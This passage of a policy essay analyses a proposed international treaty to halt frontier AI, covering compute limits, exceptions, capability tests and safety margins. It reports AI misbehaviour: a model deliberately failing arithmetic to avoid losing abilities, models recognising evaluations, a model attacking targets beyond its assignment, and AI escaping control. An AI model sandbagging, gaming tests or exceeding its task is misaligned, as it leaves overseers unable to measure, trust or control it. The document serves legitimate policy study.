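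The wording of the research rules would matter a lot to universities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, restricts any improvement in frontier methods that makes models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under that text, a student who found a way to run an existing model on half the electricity would be doing restricted research. The November text is narrower, but it is not entirely clear whether it would cover the student's work. Its article mentions improvements to training, but according to the drafters' notes, the ban must also cover better algorithms for running models.

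To enforce the rules, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Monitoring the company staff seems manageable, but monitoring everyone who attends the conferences would mean questioning a large part of an academic field about its ideas, and a small team working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers could still escape notice. Scher considers this one of the plan's weak points. The website includes a guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter 99.9% of people. It gives no evidence for the number, but most academics need grants and publications, and a ban would take away both.

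### A self-driving company

Article IV lists self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations among the activities that could get a carve-out (an exception for work judged safe). A self-driving car company with a carve-out could train models above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or could expect routine approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Its cars already on the road would keep using their current models.

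The carve-out would be easy to justify for a system that can only drive. But a company might prefer to start from a general model trained on both images and language, because it can already recognize a school bus and interpret a police officer's raised hand. Further training would then improve a general-purpose model, and the technical body would have to decide whether the result was still a driving system. The website supports exceptions for medical AI only if it stays clear of "dangerous generality", and the same concern would apply to AI for self-driving cars.

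National rivalry could also block exceptions. The United States and China could each veto any exception, so an American car company seeking one would need China, which has car makers of its own, not to object. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead requires two thirds of a fifteen-member council to agree, so it would take six countries to block an exception. Giving the two leading AI powers a veto may make them more willing to sign, but it would leave other countries' companies dependent on both.

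The company might also want a chip for its cars that drains the battery less. The draft lists the design of more efficient AI chips as restricted research, because data centres with such chips would be easier to hide. But the article restricts only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect, so the company could argue that a chip for a car does neither. Nobody could be sure until the technical body ruled on it.

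### Open models and the next frontier model

A developer of open models publishes the parameters so that anyone can download a model and run it. Models already published would stay in use, because the drafters accept that nobody can stop people from running them. Users could also adapt them within the post-training limit. Article IV does not forbid publishing new models that comply with the rules, but those models would have to be small. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its replacement could use at most a fifth of that. In the past, developers could make up for less compute with better methods, but the agreement would restrict research into those methods. For many years, the most capable legal open model might therefore be an updated version of an old one.

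A frontier laboratory that wanted to train a successor to its best model would have to stop. The limit is far below what such models now take:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok-3 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |

The first three figures come from the drafters. The other two are outside estimates, because neither OpenAI nor xAI, which released Grok-3 in early 2025, has published its own. Grok-3 would still be far over the limit even if its estimate were ten times too high.

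A laboratory with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Because a company could break the treaty that quickly, the draft calls for continuous monitoring and not just an annual report.

The laboratory could still sell access to its existing models and build products around them. Much of a coding assistant's usefulness comes from the software that lets the model open files, run tests and try again, and a company can improve that software without training anything. Scher imagines OpenAI giving up frontier training to work only on products, with auditors inside the company to check that it does. The technical body would monitor this work too, because a new way of prompting an old model might make it much more capable. The body could then tighten the limits.

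### What the drafters admit it would cost

The drafters concede that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", but they don't estimate how much benefit the world would lose. They also expect it to impose costs on industry and financial markets, end America's lead in AI and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They accept this because they think continuing the AI race is worse, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable.

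Under the treaty, ChatGPT's maker could refresh the chatbot's knowledge every few months, but its general ability would stay close to where it was when the treaty began. The website makes this loss sound smaller. According to the website, most people wouldn't feel the effects, "ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often", and society mostly isn't asking for the improvements it would miss. The surveys of American consumers give this some support, since the average value that users placed on AI stopped rising in mid-2026.

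How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts. The treaty would have no end date, and its drafters think the halt might last decades. One condition they suggest for lifting it is a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control. In a two-year halt, users would miss a few product releases. If Dario Amodei is right about what AI could do for medicine, they could miss most of the cures he hopes for in a thirty-year halt, unless specialised systems found them instead.

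### Does the plan still fit the models of late 2026?

The hospital keeps its chatbot only because the drafters believed that no existing model was dangerous to run. They write that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, and that if one already existed, governments would have to control inference too. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Scher said in a talk that month that the agreement could allow inference because, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous model, and that otherwise it would need different limits.

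The models of late 2026 probably no longer meet this condition. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, and another of its models wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, some of them apparently containing original results. Neither fact proves that a model could cause a catastrophe or take over AI research. But the drafters' judgement was cautious, and it was about much weaker models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* still states, in its July 2026 conference version, that the agreement would be sufficient "if implemented today". That sentence was already in the November 2025 text, so it isn't evidence that the drafters have checked the newer models and found them safe. A government negotiating now would do better to assume that it needs some control over how people use the most capable models.

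Controlling a dangerous model would be fairly simple if it ran only on its maker's servers. The company could check who its customers are, screen their requests or withdraw the model. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, though the drafters don't know how thorough the screening is. A dangerous open model would be much harder to control. The treaty would leave groups of 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and together those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about a trillion parameters if each takes up one byte. Inspectors would have to monitor many more computers or accept that some people could run the model undetected.

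Even so, most current users could probably keep the AI they have now. An older model would be good enough for writing up a hospital's notes, for example. Security researchers, mathematicians and others whose work depends on the newest systems would lose access to them.

### An earlier treaty and a current bill

The treaty Andrea Miotti drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) deals much more bluntly with dangerous existing models. Miotti, who now heads ControlAI, also set the upper limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but he would ban possessing and using any model above it as well as building one. Everyone using GPT-4, including hospitals that relied on it, would have to stop. The ban would have covered only a few models in 2023 but, by MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 by mid-2025.

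Miotti's lower threshold is 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which MIRI's monitoring begins. A university with 16 H100s would reach it in less than a day. Anyone developing or using a model between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits, so the rules would cover the insurance firm as well as the company that made its model. The treaty would also forbid human-level AI, however little compute it took. It defines this as human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which some people would say today's chatbots already achieve.

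MIRI's later draft closes a loophole in how Miotti counts compute. He defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, which are faster to process. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers. If four 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, V3's total falls from 3 × 10²⁴ to below 10²⁴, and the model becomes legal. MIRI would count the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers could not bring the count below the actual number of operations.

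Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill is the closest to these drafts of any introduced in 2026, but its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the bill, a developer could still train a successor to DeepSeek-V3 with three times as much compute as the original. However, the bill's freeze also covers modifying models above the threshold. If "modification" includes the insurance firm's small training run, the firm would have more freedom to adapt a GPT-4-sized model under MIRI's treaty than under the bill.

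MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its treaty all at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by sharing information and warning each other about large training runs. In the meantime, it has supported much weaker measures. In November 2025 it called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, "an exciting step".

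## Can a treaty tell a useful model from a precursor to superintelligence?

The MIRI draft sets a limit on training compute and requires an exception for everything above it, so nobody has to judge whether a particular model is useful or dangerous. A treaty that banned only dangerous models would burden people much less, but its drafters would have to explain how an inspector could recognise one. They could define a dangerous model by the harm it might do, its test results, or the compute used to train it. All three definitions face the same difficulty, because the skill that customers use most also speeds up AI research.

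### What customers buy also speeds up AI research

Programming is the most common use of Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025 it made up 36% of conversations on the Claude website and about 44% of requests from other companies' software, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Ordinary software firms rely on such tools for much of their work. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and a study in *Science* found a similar share in American code on GitHub (both cited in Fortune, 2026).

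AI companies rely on these tools far more. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its account of using AI to develop AI. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a programming agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers use the same product to build the next Claude, and it writes about 90% of its own code, Fortune reports.

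It is less clear how much faster the work goes. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It may be a lot lower, because a large rise in code brought only a modest rise in finished releases for the developers that Demirer and colleagues followed.

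Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring research. In one, the company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

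In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Researchers scored each solution by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

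Anthropic finds that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing what to work on. It is improving, though the evidence is thin. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases. The figure for the best model from November 2025 was 51%. This test favours the models, because Anthropic only picked cases in which the human had chosen badly.

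In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI may do large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal messages and documents and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI's work.

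OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its agents do 3.1 days of work for every day of human staff work, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that this measures how much OpenAI delegates, and doesn't mean that one agent can replace three people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried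 enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

The best AI models don't seem to be improving twice as fast as before, as they should be if AI had doubled the speed of AI research. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimated trend of about 14 since September 2024. A sustained doubling would have meant around 28 points a year.

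Simple arithmetic shows how Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace. Suppose the 26% took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take half of the work off people's hands completely. In practice people still spend time supervising the 26%, and AI also speeds up much of the remainder, so the real figure could be lower or higher than 1.35. Experiments also need chips, and a quicker programmer doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

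Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. This length used to double every seven months, and Anthropic reports that it now doubles roughly every four. But METR dates the faster trend from about 2024, when Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so AI's help with AI research can't have caused much of the speedup at first. The Epoch figures have a weakness too, because work done in the summer of 2026 will mostly show up in later models.

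A treaty could therefore ban too much or too little. Banning every model that helps with AI research would ban all the leading coding assistants. If the ban applied only after proof that AI had doubled the pace, every model described so far would be legal, and the proof would arrive some months after the doubling.

### Selling one model with two levels of access

Perhaps a company could sell a model's useful abilities and withhold the dangerous ones. OpenAI tried this with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, it announced in its post *Path to Astra* that this was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI released a public version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of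 testers would get its full cyber abilities.

OpenAI divided access to Astra, but it had trained only one model. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an early version without OpenAI's classifiers, the separate programs that screen out dangerous cyber requests. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs in a simulated network. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. Anyone who stole Astra's parameters could run it without the classifiers.

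A treaty that regulated products could accept this arrangement. One that regulated training would have to allow or forbid the whole model.

Skill at AI research would also be harder to withhold than skill at hacking. A classifier has some chance of recognising a request to break into a hospital's network. It would be much less likely to recognise AI research in a request to find out why a program keeps crashing on 5,000 chips, because a weather service could send almost the same request as an AI laboratory.

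### Defining dangerous AI by the harm it could do

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban based only on that definition would prohibit almost nothing that people find useful, but it would also miss every precursor. For example, an AI that did all of OpenAI's research would be legal until it, or something it had built, could kill everyone.

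Whether a model met the definition would depend partly on conditions outside the model. Suppose an AI's only workable plan was to order the DNA of a deadly virus from a commercial laboratory. As long as every such laboratory checked its orders, the plan would fail and the AI wouldn't count as superintelligent. If one stopped checking, the same AI would become illegal.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay by a corporate lawyer, objects that a law forbidding whatever leads to human extinction can't take effect until nobody is left to enforce it. Courts can use vague definitions in ordinary cases because society survives their mistakes. When a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is terrible for a few people, but other courts can learn from it. The lawyer also expects companies to treat a vague ban as they treat tax law, complying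 with its wording while defeating most of its purpose.

The objection is a little too strong, because MIRI's wording refers to what an AI could do, not what it has done. In principle, a court could establish what an AI is capable of before any harm occurred, just as an expert can show that a gun works without shooting anyone. But nobody knows how to run the equivalent test on an AI, so unless it were allowed to carry out its plan, experts could only argue about whether the plan would succeed.

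*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids such arguments by presuming that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Under Singapore's drug law, courts similarly presume that anyone caught with more than two grams of heroin intends to sell it, but the defendant can try to prove that it was for personal use. MIRI's definition includes no such defence.

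The presumption makes the ban enforceable, but it also means that the definition by harm hardly matters. If a group of hospitals trained a model on medical records using twice the permitted compute and without asking for permission, they would legally be building superintelligence, however harmless the model was. A developer who found a way to build something dangerous within the limits would not fall under the presumption. In both cases the compute limit would decide the outcome, so the definition can't work any better than that limit.

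### Testing what a model can do

The lawyer would prefer to ban specific abilities, much as nuclear inspectors look for set quantities of plutonium. The essay's examples, meant only as illustrations, are a model's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically. These abilities are closer to what people fear than a number of operations is. Legality would depend on them regardless of a model's size, so a large model with none of them would be legal.

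The main drawback is that an inspector would have to wait until a model existed to test it, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. By then, somebody could steal it. Testing partly trained versions would help if dangerous abilities appear gradually, but would help less if they appear during post-training or when a customer later connects the model to better tools.

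Tests are also becoming too short to measure what the most capable models can do. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A treaty might set its threshold at two months of skilled work, roughly what it takes to write a good research paper. That is about 340 working hours, or 21 times as long. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, they will reach that threshold about a year and a half after Mythos Preview, in late 2027. To check whether a model had reached it, inspectors would need a set of two-month tasks and people to do them for comparison. Having one person attempt each of a hundred tasks would take nearly 17 years of expert work.

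Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are much more capable, so they may well be better at recognising tests.

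A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got many easy arithmetic questions wrong after reading a document that said its developers would remove its mathematical ability if it scored too well. A treaty with capability limits would put every advanced model in much the same position. Developers would also have a reason to want low scores. Volkswagen used software far simpler than a language model to make its diesel cars detect an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted.

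Even with perfect tests, a limit on abilities would ban useful systems. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks, which gave defenders a chance to fix them before criminals found them. The same model also made training code run 52 times as fast. A treaty that banned AI better than human experts at either task would have banned this model.

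OpenAI has already set itself a limit based on what its models can do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model becomes "Critical" for self-improvement if it is a research agent of superhuman ability, or if it can produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

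This limit would probably take effect too late. If "several months" means six, developers would make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the limit applied. By then the company might have a model far beyond the one that should have made it stop. A superhuman research agent could already do what the limit is meant to prevent. OpenAI also doesn't explain how to measure a generation of improvement, and it may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similar system without similar safeguards. A treaty could remove that pressure, because the competitor would face the same limit. It would still need an earlier trigger, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, and a reliable way to measure that pace.

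### Counting compute before training starts

An inspector can estimate compute before training begins, which gives it a great advantage over the alternatives. The total can't exceed the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours a compute limit for this reason. It adds that tests for dangerous abilities only find dangers somebody has thought of, whereas a compute limit also applies to models with dangers nobody has thought of.

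You can't tell what a model is for from the total compute used to train it. EvolutionaryScale says it used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. That is just above the MIRI draft's limit, so a biologist would need an exception to train a successor of the same size. A criminal group could train a much smaller model solely to write malicious software, and its compute would attract no attention.

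A compute limit also ages, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If a model takes C operations today, the limit is L and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until the same capability fits under the limit is

t = ln(C / L) / ln(r)

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is 20 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year, as in the draft, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 2.7 years (ln(20) / ln(3)). GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this would be possible by the end of 2025. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, it would take 1.7 years. The table gives the result for several rates, and for Grok-3, which took about 460 times the limit.

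| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until GPT-4's capability fits the limit | Years until Grok-3's capability fits the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2.7 |

DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. It came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is less than GPT-4 took by a factor of nearly seven, so compute fell about threefold a year. Because DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen somewhat faster. But DeepSeek may have saved compute by training on text generated by other companies' models, which would make its methods look more efficient than they were.

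### How fast does a compute limit age?

The published estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly improvement at between two and six times, based on a 2024 study. The MIRI draft's threefold figure also comes from a 2024 study, so the two estimates may not be independent.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a more direct method. Its researchers compared older models with newer ones that matched their capability using less compute, and calculated the yearly reduction for each pair. Compute fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of around 10. The researchers had few pairs and call the method "quite unreliable". At 400 times a year, GPT-4's capability would fit under the limit in six months, but one extreme pair is poor evidence for a general rate.

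Algorithmic progress may be slower for smaller training runs. One 2024 estimate put the gain from better algorithms at 22,000 times over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-created old and new methods on small models and found that the newer methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over ten years might be only 20 times, or 1.35 times a year. At that slower rate, GPT-4's capability would take ten years to fit under the limit.

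The faster rate is probably the better guide for a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a run of that size is enormous by historical standards and uses a hundred million times as much compute as the researchers' small runs. If the slower rate applied instead, the treaty's limit would stay effective for longer than trends at the frontier suggest.

The same study found that progress is very uneven. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the measured gain came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer. Most of the rest came from better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. If a treaty lowered its limit by the same factor every year, based on average progress, it might be stricter than necessary for several years and then far too loose once someone invented an improvement as large as the transformer.

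Each reduction in the limit would also further restrict useful AI. At the threefold rate, keeping the permitted capability constant would mean lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft's monitoring now begins, in a little over four years. The protein designers would then be allowed only a hundredth as much compute because chatbots had improved. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, and how quickly the limit became outdated would depend mostly on how well they worked.

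Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using tests to decide when to lower the compute limit. A panel would track a broad set of abilities, without trying to find the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. Whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the panel would lower the limit. After DeepSeek-V3, for example, it might have lowered a limit meant to keep out GPT-4 by a factor of nearly seven. This would make better use of tests than a ban on specific abilities, because an error in one test would matter less. But the panel could only react to models it knew about, so a company that found a much better method and kept it secret could use it for a while under the old limit.

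### Improvements that a compute limit misses

A model can also improve without further training, because running it for longer on each problem often gives better answers. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition with one attempt at each. When o1 made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program chose among them, it solved 93%.

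A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to make 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long. That is far below the treaty's limits, and none of it counts as training. A permitted model that runs for a long time might therefore solve problems that a forbidden model could solve at the first attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such methods as a departure from earlier progress, which came mostly from more training compute and data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its limits depend on training remaining the main source of progress, and that there are early signs of this changing.

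Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, causes a different problem. The MIRI draft counts it as training, but it can add a lot of ability with relatively little compute when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Once somebody has paid for this training, others can copy the resulting model's abilities cheaply.

DeepSeek showed this in January 2025. It took about 800,000 worked answers, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, and used them to train much smaller models that other companies had published. One of these had 32 billion parameters. After the training it solved 73% of the problems in the 2024 edition of the same mathematics competition, compared with 39% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, going through them once would take

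6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the amount that needs approval under the MIRI draft. The draft's list of approved techniques wouldn't apply either, because it only covers larger runs. A company could repeat what DeepSeek did without asking anyone, and could use answers from a better model than R1.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* predicts that if nobody defines the dangerous abilities precisely, policymakers will fall back on compute limits and company lawyers will look for gaps like this one. Lower limits on post-training would close this gap, but the insurance firm that adapts a model to its own claims would then need permission too. Its training run uses less than a tenth of the compute that DeepSeek's copy does. The firm and the copier use the same method, and only the contents of their training data differ,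 so an inspector would have to read the data to tell them apart.

A treaty could combine the two measures by requiring permission for training runs above a compute threshold and granting it based on test results. A successor to ESM3 would pass, because a model that only designs proteins can't write training software. A very large general model that did well at AI research would fail. A better coding assistant would be harder to judge. Customers would buy it for its programming skill, but inspectors would want to refuse it because that skill could also be used to write training software.

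## Why not set the limit just below the point of danger?

The MIRI draft sets its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP far below the frontier because nobody knows the danger point, the level of capability at which AI could escape human control or lead quickly to superintelligence. The distance between the legal limit and the danger point is the safety margin. A wider margin leaves more room for mistakes but also rules out more AI that would be useful.

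### The argument for a wide margin

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the uncertainty with primate brains in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on their book's website. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's but otherwise very similar, with no missing part that would explain why only humans have walked on the moon. Someone who had seen only the brains couldn't have told where the important threshold lay. AI developers likewise can't tell whether a new model crosses such a threshold until they run it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people might be able to work safely close to the point of danger if they understood intelligence well enough, but that humanity is currently "sprinting toward a cliff-edge in the dark and fog".

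The comparison is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single case, and people had modern brains for a couple of hundred thousand years before any of them reached the moon. Much of the difference may come from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on, which language models have had from the start. But recent AI models have surprised their makers too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that Anthropic "stumbled upon" its Mythos model's ability to hack as well as a national government can. The company then began a project to strengthen cyber defences, so the surprise didn't lead straight to disaster. Still, Anthropic discovered the ability after the training that a treaty would have had to stop.

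The compute needed to reach the danger point also falls after governments set a limit, because methods improve. Some of the margin would be gone before the treaty took effect. If the treaty took effect three years after negotiators chose the limit, and methods improved threefold a year, a run at the limit would achieve what had required 27 times as much compute when they chose it.

Companies would then train up to the limit, because customers would prefer their models to ones trained with a tenth of the permitted compute. If fifty developers did this, the most dangerous model would probably come from the one with the best methods, so a limit that was safe for the average developer might be too high. Some developers would also take risks that other people would refuse. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that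 selfish actors should be willing to accept a higher risk.

Inspectors need time to react when somebody breaks the rules. Breakout time, a measure that nuclear inspectors also use, is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability. Suppose training becomes dangerous at 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a laboratory with 100,000 H100 chips would take about 129 days to reach that point. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the run would be legal for the first 117 days, leaving inspectors 12 days to stop it. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would become illegal within three hours, leaving them more than four months.

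The wider margin doesn't slow the laboratory down, so it helps only if inspectors notice the violation early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that breakout might be too quick under its own rules, because the chips would still exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

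The last step in the argument is that crossing the point of danger even once may be irreversible. Regulators usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, they ground the aircraft, find the fault and tighten the rules. If an AI escaped human control for good, nobody could tighten the rules afterwards. This step matters most to the argument, because if people could recover from crossing the point of danger, a treaty could start with a high limit and lower it after the first serious accident. So someone who expects humans to regain control should accept a narrower margin than MIRI does.

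### How much risk would each limit carry?

A simple calculation shows how these steps work together. Suppose that, with today's methods, the danger point is somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and that each tenfold interval in this range is equally likely to contain it. These numbers are invented for illustration. If L is the legal limit and methods have since become m times as efficient, the chance that a run at the limit crosses the danger point is

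P = (log₁₀(L × m) − 26) / 4

If the formula gives less than 0, the chance is zero, and if it gives more than 1, a crossing is certain.

| Limit (FLOP) | At once | Methods 10 times better | 100 times better | 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 10²⁵ | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 10²⁷ | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. A limit of 10²⁷ would therefore carry a 25% risk immediately and a 50% risk two years later, while a limit of 10²⁴ would carry no risk for about four years.

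A limit of 10²⁶ is safe on the first day in this example, so lowering it to 10²⁴ protects only against better methods. A treaty that slowed AI research would therefore need a smaller margin. If restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.5 times, a limit of 10²⁴ would stay safe for about eleven years, and a limit of 10²⁵ for nearly six. The more tightly governments restricted research, the larger the models they could allow.

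Raising the limit is worthwhile if

extra benefit > extra chance of crossing × chance that a crossing is catastrophic × loss in a catastrophe

Raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP adds a 25% chance of crossing the point of danger immediately. If a crossing would certainly kill all eight billion people, that is two billion expected deaths. Suppose the better models prevented five million cancer deaths a year, half the present toll. They would take 400 years to prevent as many deaths as the higher limit was expected to cause, or 40 years if only one crossing in ten were catastrophic. If the lower limit delayed these models by ten years, the higher limit would save more lives than it risked only if it added less than about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. This calculation leaves out every benefit except cancer cures, but it also assumes that models below 10²⁷ FLOP could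 find those cures.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed range:

| Range of the danger point (FLOP) | Limit of 10²⁷, at once | Limit of 10²⁷, methods 100 times better | Limit of 10²⁴, at once | Limit of 10²⁴, methods 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 10²⁸ to 10³² | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ to 10³² | 38% | 63% | 0% | 25% |

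If the range starts at 10²⁸, a limit of 10²⁷ is safe for about two years at the threefold rate. Governments could allow much larger models during that time and lower the limit later. The last row is for someone much less sure where the danger lies. For that person, even 10²⁴ is safe only on the first day, and every improvement in methods adds some risk.

### If present methods can't reach superintelligence

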